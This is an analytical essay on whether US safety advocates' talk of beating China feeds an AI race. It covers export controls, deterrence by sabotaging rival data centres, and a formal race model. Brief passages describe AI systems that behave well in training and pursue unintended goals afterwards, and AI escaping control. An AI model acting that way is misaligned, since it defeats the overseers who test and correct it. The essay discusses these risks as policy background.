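# Does arguing for AI safety in the language of American dominance feed the AI race?

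## What the argument says and how it could feed a race

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who seek rules or restraint to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Some advocates in the United States argue that America must stay ahead of China in AI and that safety measures are part of that effort. Critics in AI ethics and arms control, along with some safety advocates, object that this argument strengthens the rivalry that makes AI dangerous. Its defenders usually reply that policymakers in Washington won't listen to any other argument.

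The advocates ask for quite different things. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, called for a pause in the largest AI experiments. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes it as the first American proposal of its kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) surveys other advocates' proposals for international limits on building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most mental work), or at least for joint safety research between rival countries.

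### Why a race adds to the danger

An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up, or takes less care, because it expects the other to get ahead. Two countries can both build AI quickly for reasons of their own without racing in this sense, and a race can start from one side's mistaken belief about the other. People worry about the language of American dominance because talk can change what each side expects.

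The worry rests on the alignment problem, which is that an AI system may pursue goals its designers did not intend. Developers train systems by rewarding good behaviour, but systems with different goals can behave equally well in training and then act differently afterwards. It takes time to find out which goals a system has. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI (AI that matches people at most mental work) is quicker to build without attention to safety, so a developer who fears losing has a reason to move money and staff from safety research to speed. Rivals also keep more secret and share less of what they learn about safety. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious of them may decide for everyone what is safe enough to build.

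One danger of a race is war. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes what facilitators saw in *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which players act as governments and AI firms. Even when safety work had gone well, games frequently ended in failure because a state that had fallen behind started a conflict to keep its rival from locking in power. The players were only guessing at what governments would do.

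In an ordinary arms race, a side could at least hope to win. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in Time in May 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be a losing move even for the side that finishes first. Whether rushing is a losing move depends, she says, on factors such as how much safer a slower pace would be, how much one side's precautions protect everyone, and whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster. People who tell Washington what a Chinese victory would mean are making a claim about the last of these factors.

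### Security, leadership and dominance

Advocates who appeal to the national interest do so in three quite different ways, and the criticism does not apply equally to each.

People who use security language argue that AI needs rules because it could endanger the nation, whoever builds it. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, made this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. If several powers reasoned this way, it would amount to "global Russian roulette". The threat here is the race itself, with America as one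 of the players, so it is hard to accuse the passage of stirring up rivalry. Critics in AI ethics object to something else. According to Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, portraying AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to own it, which would mean that a speaker can feed the race without mentioning China.

Leadership language argues that safety measures help the United States keep its lead. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) offers an early, mild version. It calls American leadership imperative but adds, "Leading, however, does not mean winning." For Pascal and Hwang, writing as foreign-policy and ethics specialists, leadership included shaping the rules for AI, spreading its benefits and steadying relations between the great powers. On the safety side, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher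 at OpenAI, and the writer Grace Werner titled an April 2025 essay "America first meets safety first". The essay appeared in *AI Frontiers*, the Center for AI Safety's magazine, and its title pairs the president's slogan with the safety cause as if the two were natural partners. The weakness of this language is that it makes a rule's value depend on what the rule does for the lead, so the case for a safety test weakens once someone shows that the test causes a three-month delay.

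People who use dominance language argue that the United States must beat China, and they present safety measures as part of winning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, an AI company that presents itself as safety-minded, came close to this in an October 2024 essay proposing what he called an "entente strategy". As Transformer summarises it, allied countries would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to key chips. Authoritarian states would then have to choose between liberalising to get a share of the benefits and facing a superior military. This language names an adversary and describes its defeat, and every objection the critics raise applies to it.

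Arguments are easier to classify than the people who make them, because the same person can make different kinds. Wang, who put his name to the warning about Russian roulette, had also bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

That advertisement matched the mood of the new administration. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day. OpenAI's submission on the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than thirty times, by Transformer's count, and the plan itself opened by describing a race for "global dominance". Officials under Joe Biden had also thought in terms of a race, but had concluded that it required export controls, meaning legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Their successors concluded that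 it required fewer rules at home and wider sales of American technology abroad. By September 2026 Trump was announcing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These examples all come from companies and officials, not safety advocates. Advocates had an obvious incentive to adapt, and the Brundage and Werner title suggests that some did, though one title is weak evidence about a whole movement.

### The first full statement of the worry

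The criticism is older than ChatGPT. Two Cambridge researchers finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) in November 2017, a few months after China's government published its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The short paper, which shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics the following year, treated the dangers of an AI race narrative separately from the dangers of an actual race.

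An actual race rewards developers for cutting corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict. The narrative of a race can do damage before anyone speeds up. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines that discusses this distinction, explains that people who believe they are in a race come to see ethical considerations as impediments and stop treating AI research as a cooperative global project. The narrative may also bring on the race it describes. The slides for a talk by Ó hÉigeartaigh, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), include the line "Beliefs matter". They also include the question "What if race is won?", which points to a third worry, that even a race that ends without an accident leaves the winner with enormous power.

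In their 2018 paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that the race rhetoric reflected real shifts, with companies competing for a small pool of researchers and states announcing grand ambitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since taken a harder view, and in a 2026 chapter that Rendall and colleagues cite, he concludes that the story of a China bent on reaching superintelligence first is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In the 2018 paper, the two authors also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI and asked what researchers could do about the risks. They saw researchers as people who might calm the rhetoric, and the complaint that safety advocates might join in came later.

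### Five links between the words and a race

"It feeds the race" combines at least five claims. Each involves different people, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

Talk of beating China may raise what theorists who model races call enmity. A side's enmity is how much worse it thinks a safe victory for its rival would be than a safe victory for itself. A developer with low enmity can be careful, because losing to a careful rival is tolerable. One who believes that the rival's victory would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe will run a high risk of catastrophe to prevent that victory. An advocate who describes Chinese victory as ruin to get an official's attention may push the official towards that belief, unless the official already held it.

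The same words may alarm China. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, applied this idea to AI companies' statements, eight months before her essay with Brundage. The companies were addressing Washington, she wrote, but Chinese leaders were listening too. If those leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would have to catch up, whatever it took, or stop the country ahead, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips or moving against Taiwan. Her examples of Chinese reactions are limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund. Those followed American export controls, though, so it is difficult to tell what effect the statements had on their own.

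Opponents of regulation can use the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047 that told Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Such arguments rely on the premises that America must win and that rules slow it down. A safety advocate who uses dominance language has conceded the first premise and can dispute only the second, on which companies can claim to know more than anyone else.

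The argument could also change what "safety" means. Scholars of international relations use the term securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures and secrecy become acceptable. Werner adds that the relevant audience must accept this framing. When it does, the main danger can shift from losing control of AI to the wrong country controlling it. Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, made this shift when he wrote in a post that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". An advocate of testing and an official who wants a bigger lead can then both say they favour safety while meaning incompatible things.

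Finally, the argument may make it harder for its advocates to call for a slowdown later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that America should build a healthy lead so that it could later "cash in" part of it to get safety right. Under this plan, someone must eventually call for slowing down and letting the rival narrow the gap. Advocates who have spent years telling officials that a shrinking lead is a disaster are badly placed to do that. Anthropic's essays on China create the same difficulty for the company, which also sells AI.

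### Would the talk be as strong without them?

None of this shows that safety advocates are to blame unless their words made a difference. Any answer has to consider whether the race talk would be as strong if they had never used it.

Much of the race rhetoric began outside the AI safety movement. Transformer traces the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when a defence contractor and a think tank described China's AI plan as a challenge on the scale of the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, then under pressure over Facebook's handling of personal data, told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Defence companies used the same fear to seek contracts. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* treats the arms-race framing as a critical asset for American AI firms because it brings them government support.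 Firms with that incentive did not need safety advocates to teach them the argument. OpenAI is harder to classify as either a company or an advocate, because in 2017 it was a non-profit laboratory with safety among its founding aims. That year its head, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep pace. One official later judged that this was a sales pitch.

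People close to the safety movement play a larger part in the version of the story in which the race is to build AGI. Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford, was among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government and two of the research centres that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer reports this even though its main funder is the same foundation, now renamed. The account shows influence over policy more clearly than over rhetoric, and working for export controls is different from using dominance language.

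Events since January 2025 offer a rough test of how much talk of an AI race depends on safety-minded analysts. Several of Trump's advisers reject the idea that AGI is near, including Sriram Krishnan, who called it "a distraction". They still talk of a race, but now define winning it as worldwide adoption of American technology. Safety-minded analysts had done the most to bring the belief that AGI is near into this talk. The talk has survived among people who dropped that belief, which suggests that its strength today owes little to those analysts. It is still unclear whether it would have taken hold as firmly under Biden without their help.

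*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* says that those who favour racing commonly claim China would race whatever America did, and oiip's *The Great AI Game* calls the contest between the two countries "genuinely first-past-the-post". If whoever gets there first really does win, gentler language would change little. Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear to be racing towards superintelligence, but might feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold.

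The answer matters more for some of the five links than for others. If companies and officials would have used the same rhetoric anyway, then advocates added little to American hostility or Chinese alarm. Opponents of regulation would also have had their slogan, though it may persuade more people once those who call for caution have endorsed it. But advocates' own commitments constrain them whatever others say.

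## Why some advocates argue from American leadership

Some advocates argue from American leadership because they expect officials to listen to someone who can explain how a safety measure serves the United States. They also expect some of those officials to enact the measure, and they expect it to restrain someone whose haste is dangerous. This strategy can fail even if they are right about the officials, because a law can pass without restraining anyone who matters for safety.

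### Superintelligence as a defence problem

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the most careful version of the case. It addresses readers who think in terms of national security and starts with dangers they already recognise. A sudden advance in AI could upset the balance between the great powers, and AI hackers or virologists could let a small group of terrorists do enormous harm. The paper presents loss of control as another threat to the state.

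Hendrycks and his co-authors reject three responses. A hands-off policy leaves all of these dangers in place. A moratorium would depend on rivals stopping too, with no good way to check that they had. An American rush to monopolize superintelligence and dominate everyone else assumes that China would not interfere. They think China would be more likely to sabotage the project.

They base their alternative on that prediction and call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival closing in on superintelligence has two reasons to wreck the project. The rival may gain overwhelming military power if it succeeds, and the disaster may reach everyone if it loses control. Data centres are fairly easy to wreck, by covert cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by missile. Each state knows the other has the motive and the means,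 so neither dares to make an open bid for dominance. The plan also includes mandatory testing, controls that keep chips and dangerous models away from rogue actors, and investment in American chip factories.

Under this plan, America stays strong but does not try to reach superintelligence first, a distinction that a press release can easily obscure. In CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, Varun Krovi, who runs the centre's lobbying arm, urged policymakers to adopt the strategy "to ensure U.S. leadership". A list beneath his remarks warns of sabotage against any state that bids for dominance, but does not say explicitly that this includes the United States.

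*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a scholarly critique, gives arguments for and against the proposal. Fear of sabotage would slow both sides down, as opponents of racing want. But it would probably delay the most advanced systems rather than stop them for good, and it relies on the threat of military escalation. If projects were very hard to hack or sabotage, a state that wanted to stop one could threaten only missile strikes. This is awkward for AI safety advocates, who generally want developers to guard their data centres better, because better security would make deterrence depend more on missiles.

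### Getting a hearing

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, lobbies Congress for the AI Policy Network, a group concerned with the arrival of AGI. In June 2025 he testified to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that America was in two races with China (Beall, 2025). The first was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, where he wanted America to "dominate", partly through "deregulation and acceleration". The second was towards superintelligence, a race he said "cannot be won – only survived". He proposed telling Beijing that America would out-compete it commercially and militarily, but was open to a narrow dialogue on superintelligence and perhaps to a treaty, if both sides could verify it.

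Beall gives the hawks everything they want in one race so that they will follow him in the other. That limits what he asks for. His prepared statement proposes no domestic safety rule, such as a requirement that American developers must meet before releasing a model, and the only restraint it does propose depends on Beijing's agreement. A member of Congress could accept nearly every word and still vote for less regulation. Beall went further in the discussion, where, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*, he argued for "smart guardrails" now, saying that a regulatory overcorrection was a large part of why America lacks ready nuclear energy.

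His organisation asks for more than his statement did. The website Legis1 reports that the organisation lobbies for federal testing of advanced AI and safeguards against proliferation. In this connection, it mentions the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced systems, and the VET AI Act, which would set up a framework for outside audits. Measures like these deal with what American developers build, so they are a better test of the strategy than anything aimed at China.

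Other groups that court Republicans also tie safety to leadership. The Alliance for Secure AI wants baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after release. Its *Our Priorities* says that the handling of AI's challenges will shape "U.S. leadership for decades". Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement. According to the *Alliance for Secure AI* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, the group opposed both the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 and Trump's executive order on state laws that December. So a group can talk about American leadership without accepting that leadership requires fewer rules.

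Such groups do get to make their case to lawmakers. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office, describes a meeting at which Beall warned members of Congress that the country could lose its competitive edge if they failed to act on national security concerns. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the same meeting that he didn't think AI was "going to kill us", but he still wanted serious government funding for safety research. His position gives some support to the defenders, since it shows that a person can reject the extinction argument and still back part of the safety agenda, but it doesn't show that talk of China persuaded him.

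Some Republicans have gone beyond listening and backed guardrails. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that Public First Action, an AI safety group, is spending that sum on such Republicans, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton. Here too it is hard to say what persuaded them. The senators may have had their own reasons, and a group with $15 million can get attention however it words its arguments.

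Advocates who get a hearing by appealing to American leadership also can't be sure what the listener will do. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans often invoked the race with China to justify very different policies. Representative Andy Barr, for example, warned that America was close to losing because China was building coal-fired power stations. Barr already believes that America must stay ahead, so an advocate who tells him this still has to make the case for testing models.

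### What the advocates won

Export controls on chips are the clearest success safety advocates can point to. The Biden administration imposed them in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In its last days it added the AI Diffusion framework, which sorted countries into tiers. Allies could buy freely, other countries could buy limited amounts, and adversaries could receive neither advanced chips nor the weights of closed models (the numbers that make up a trained AI system, kept private by its developer). Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on emerging technology, called the rule "national security 101" and compared it to keeping missile blueprints from countries that work with China.

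The group's next success came quickly but was soon reversed. In April 2025 it wrote to ask the Trump administration to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits. Within days the Commerce Department said it would require a licence for H20 exports. MacKenzie noted in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s* that Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of the chips, and the group's reaction began, "If we want America to lead the world on AI". In May the administration dropped the diffusion framework. In July it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, and in December Trump approved sales of a stronger chip, the H200. By then officials had decided that selling American chips abroad was a form of leadership, so an appeal to leadership gave them no reason to stop the sales.

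The campaign then moved to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* lists Carson among the bill's backers, along with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. They argued partly that chips were scarce at home, since buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about a year ahead. In 2026 the same group endorsed more bills. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced two of them, the MATCH Act and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to Rocco's *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*.

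China hawks with no particular interest in AI safety want much the same laws as safety advocates. *Stop Giving China Our AI Chips*, an appeal from the conservative lobby Heritage Action, supports three of the bills in the table below. Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst, told the House China committee that licensing chip exports to China was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the space race.

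| Measure | What it would do or did | Whom it restrains | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022 | Limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Chinese developers, American suppliers | The Biden administration tightened them in 2023, and the Trump administration later loosened the limits on chips |
| AI Diffusion framework, January 2025 | Sort countries into tiers for chips and closed model weights | Chinese buyers and their go-betweens, American exporters | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
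| H20 licence rule, April 2025 | Require a licence to sell the chip to China | Chinese developers, Nvidia | The administration agreed to resume sales in July 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before those in countries of concern | Chinese buyers, American chipmakers | Congress left it out of the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Track the location of advanced chips sold abroad | Smugglers and chip exporters | Before Congress in 2026 |
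| AI Overwatch Act | Require notice to Congress, safeguards against military use and priority for the home market | Chinese buyers, American chipmakers | Before Congress in 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Bring allies into line on chip-making equipment | Chinese chipmakers, allied suppliers | Before Congress in 2026 |

In June 2026, FDD Action's *NDAA AI Export Controls Coalition Letter* asked for chip controls in that year's defence bill, calling American leadership in AI "an urgent national security priority". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* treats chip measures as part of the Senate's package of agreed amendments to the bill. Measures in that package are far along in the legislative process, but the GAIN AI Act also came close to becoming law the year before and failed.

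### Whom the chip controls restrain

The controls do hold China back. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited computing resources "the most severe problem". CSIS thinks that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, gave the Senate Banking Committee an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours the controls. It put American production in 2026 at 6.89 million chips of a standard type and that of Huawei, China's main producer, at no more than 160,000, a ratio of at least 43 to one.

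The ratio makes the controls look somewhat more effective than they are, because Chinese companies don't rely on Huawei alone. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites analysts' estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately weakened chips have reached China through grey markets since 2022. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, recent reporting indicates that the developer of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, trained it on restricted Blackwell chips, at least partly inside China. Chinese developers do face a chip shortage, but they have still built strong models.

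American chipmakers bear part of the cost, as the $16 billion of H20 orders shows, but American AI developers bear almost none. The diffusion framework would have limited where they could send the weights of their closed models. MacKenzie reports that Carson defended it before its release, saying, "We have to play hardball with our adversaries on AI". Apart from that limit, nothing in the table would oblige OpenAI or Anthropic to test a model, delay a release or report a failure. The GAIN and Overwatch bills would move them up the queue for chips, so it is strange for a safety group to celebrate these bills if its worry is that American companies are building superintelligence too fast.

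One defence is that a larger lead would give American developers time to be more cautious, though this depends on whether they would use the time that way. Another is that chip controls create enforcement tools that a treaty would need. Governments can't enforce a limit on large training runs unless they know where the chips are, and the Chip Security Act would begin to provide that information. CAIS Action Fund supports location checks on chips and says that companies, not the government, would have to prove where the chips are. It also says that the act "Makes America More Competitive". If chip tracking one day makes a treaty possible, that slogan will have helped bring it about. This is the best argument the chip campaign offers for the strategy, though the treaty use that the advocates care about is still hypothetical.

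It is also unclear how much their support added. Safety-minded officials helped create the original controls, but Heritage Action and FDD Action back the 2026 bills and would want them even if nobody had ever worried about losing control of AI. Appeals to leadership have done best when they supported policies that hawks already wanted. Hawks have less reason to want the bills on testing and auditing American models, which are still proposals, according to Legis1.

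Even on chips, people who want American leadership disagree about policy. The Washington Examiner published an opinion piece titled *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance* and another, *America won't win the AI race by ceding markets*, which argued that broad controls were the wrong way to secure the same lead. An advocate who has defended controls as a way to keep that lead then has to win an argument about market share, and Nvidia has more data on that subject.

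### How much of the lead would safety rules cost?

Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in the safety movement, offered a different defence in 2025. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race and that America should stay ahead, but denies that safety rules would use up much of the lead.

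He estimates that America has ten times China's computing power, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. He then estimates the cost of the rules under discussion, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These ask the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and check whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, run similar tests on budgets that he puts at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million, which is 0.1% of $25 billion, his low estimate for training OpenAI's next big model. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the added cost nearer to 1%. A later round of rules, with outside audits and chip tracking, might add another 1%. America's tenfold advantage would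 then shrink to about 9.8.

Alexander compares this with the effect of chip sales. The Institute for Progress estimates that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if smuggling stopped, and ten times as much if it continued. If Washington let Nvidia sell China good chips, America might add only about twice as much. Alexander therefore finds it odd that people such as David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, oppose safety rules on the grounds that America must win the race, while working to loosen chip controls. He also thinks some safety rules might extend America's lead. SB 53, for example, makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and security that stops an AI from escaping can also stop Chinese spies from stealing it.

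Alexander's estimates are rough, but even if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the rules would still reduce America's lead over China far less than open chip sales would. This is a strong answer to the claim that disclosure and testing hand the race to China.

Alexander's method works less well for rules that could cause long delays. He estimates the burden of running a test, but a test matters most when a model fails it and the developer has to hold the model back, which can take months. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports a Commerce Department analysis that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the American frontier, compared with Alexander's estimate of one to two years. On the department's estimate, a three-month delay would use up more than a third of the lead. Alexander concedes that the Chinese threat would be a relevant objection if rules ever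 became strong enough to slow American AI substantially at a time when China had solved its chip shortage. His defence therefore covers only the rules that delay developers least.

Some advocates refuse to argue from American leadership, and say they would accept a small loss of American influence in exchange for a large cut in the risk of catastrophe. They add that anyone whose real concern was American influence would seek visas for skilled workers, stable tariffs and more money for export enforcement well before repealing safety tests.

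### Only a hawk can make a deal

Richard Nixon built his career on anti-communism, and in 1972 he went to Beijing. The usual lesson is that a more conciliatory president would have been accused of surrender. Voters who would suspect a dove of accepting any terms assume that a deal must be good if a hawk makes concessions to get it. Applied to AI, this suggests that people who have been tough on China are best placed to win support for a limit on superintelligence. Beall's testimony fits this pattern by pairing the idea of a treaty with a promise to out-compete China commercially and militarily.

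The political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the general idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019) with a series of survey experiments on the American public. Respondents read about an invented president, a hawk in some versions and a dove in others, who either made or did not make a conciliatory move towards a rival country. Hawks were better placed to begin a reconciliation. Respondents had more confidence in the move when a hawk made it, and they were more likely to see a hawk who made it as a moderate. The advantage held whether the move succeeded or failed.

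For AI, the result supports less than advocates might hope. Mattes and Weeks studied presidents, and a lobbyist who talks like a hawk lacks a president's authority. They measured how Americans judge a peace move, but a deal also needs Beijing to believe the person offering it. Most importantly, their experiments assumed a hawk who was willing to make a peace move. In Washington, someone has to persuade the hawk to want one, and years of hearing that China must lose may make that harder. The experiments also didn't test whether two countries could verify a limit on AI.

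There is some evidence that a hawkish government will talk to its rival about AI safety. According to Axios, Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up some sort of protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because America held the lead. This supports advocates who argue from American leadership, since the offer came from an administration that speaks constantly of winning. But if talks depend on that lead, American officials can refuse any agreement that would narrow it, and Chinese negotiators have to accept a deal that the United States has publicly attributed to China's weakness.

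### The argument inside the safety movement

Safety advocates have argued about this among themselves since at least 2023. That August, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter said China had tried to keep its access to chips by smuggling them, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. An AI safety researcher wrote to the centre to ask who it meant by "China". Smugglers, companies buying legal chips and officials funding factories are different people with different aims. The researcher pointed out that Google and Microsoft care more about each other's chip supply than about Alibaba's, because they compete for the same customers. And Nvidia, an American company, was working around American rules to keep selling to China. Writing as though each country were a single player hides all of this, and the researcher feared that it would encourage us-against-them thinking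 and make agreements that benefit both sides harder to see.

The letter was friendly. Its writer thought the newsletter better than most, later regretted part of the letter's tone, and asked anyone who thought the criticism mistaken to explain what the country names were meant to convey. It drew little response at first, though a later reader credited the writer with seeing the problem early. The letter is weak evidence about the centre's intentions, because a careless sentence about smuggling doesn't amount to a campaign for a race, and within two years the centre's director had co-written a strategy against an American bid for monopoly. The complaint is about habit. People who use country names as shorthand can pick up the assumptions of a race without ever deciding to argue for one.

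Two participants later disagreed about how many people in the movement had favoured beating China. Nobody had counted, so both relied on memory. The first thought that many had, citing some very hawkish remarks at a recent AI security forum in Las Vegas and the export controls, which the movement's own writing had often justified as a way to beat China in AI. The second recalled that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which had funding from the movement's largest donor, had done early work debunking exaggerated claims about Chinese progress. People in the movement had supported that work because they believed that false fears made a race more likely. The second participant saw the export controls as ambiguous, since they set China back without directly speeding America up. In the end, the first granted that there had never been a consensus, and the second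 that the work on export controls was less calming than the rest.

The fullest internal critique came in early 2025 from a student of international relations, who argued against Aschenbrenner and Amodei that overwhelming technological superiority had not won the United States the war in Afghanistan, and that a state seeking dominance tends to drive others to unite against it. The student also denied that AI as a whole had to become a security matter. Advocates could press officials to treat particular things as threats, such as the unrestricted release of dangerous models or the use of AI in weapons, and leave ordinary progress alone. The student accepted export controls alongside attempts at cooperation, but wanted advocates to drop the talk of American victory.

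A sympathetic reader asked whether any of this was politically feasible. The new administration saw foreign policy as a zero-sum contest and both parties were hostile to China, so many in the movement would answer that it was too late to change course. They would say it was better to work within existing incentives, slow China down and lobby for whatever small safety improvements were on offer.

The critic had no full answer. The critic replied that technology companies were probably following Trump's foreign policy more than shaping it, and that a push from the safety movement was unlikely to outweigh their reasons for doing so. The critic suggested hedging by keeping attempts at collaboration alive and working to reduce the chance that a conflict turns nuclear. This concedes much of the defenders' view of Washington, but not that advocates have to talk like the people they are lobbying.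 Both sides left room for export controls, and advocates can ask for those without promising victory.

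## How rivalry and a lead change the care developers take

An advocate who says that America must beat China may make officials more afraid of a Chinese victory and also help pass chip controls that hold China back. In a simple mathematical model of an AI race, developers take less care when they dread a rival's victory and more care when the leader is far ahead, so these two effects may influence care in opposite ways.

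### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster for everyone, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

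In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, as in the slogan "Better dead than Red".

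Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable both are. The leader is ahead by D and chooses a safety level s. The rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety level below s − D. If it does that, it wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − D, because its safety level is its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the rival values that success at 1 − e. The rival therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

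s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

So a leader who wants to stay in front can choose a safety level of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without these steps, and assume that the leader chooses the highest safety level it allows.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. The rival's expected utility is 0.3 whether it undercuts or concedes, so it has no reason to undercut. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the rival can expect only 0.1 from conceding but still 0.3 from undercutting. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.25, which raises the chance of disaster to 75%. If the lead then doubles to 0.4, the leader can return to a safety level of 0.5.

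The lead matters in this direct way only when teams know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also model the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where no team knows even that. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
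|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Halving the enmity lowers the risk in every row. Ignorance also lowers it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, because a team that knows nothing takes moderate care, while one that knows a rival is close behind sees that it has to cut corners. The percentages are useful only for comparison, because nobody can measure a real developer's enmity or capability on these scales.

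### Applying the model to rhetoric

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss political speech, so applying their model to it goes beyond what they claim. The model also takes the level of enmity as given, so it provides no evidence that speeches change how much a government fears its rival's success.

If dominance language does raise enmity, then in the model the controls must increase the lead by at least the same proportion to keep safety from falling. A campaign that doubled enmity would need to double the lead. But in the example, a campaign that doubled the lead while raising enmity from 0.4 to 0.5 would raise the level of safety the leader can maintain from 0.5 to 0.8. The defenders of dominance language could therefore be right, but nobody has measured how much it raises enmity or how much the controls increase the lead.

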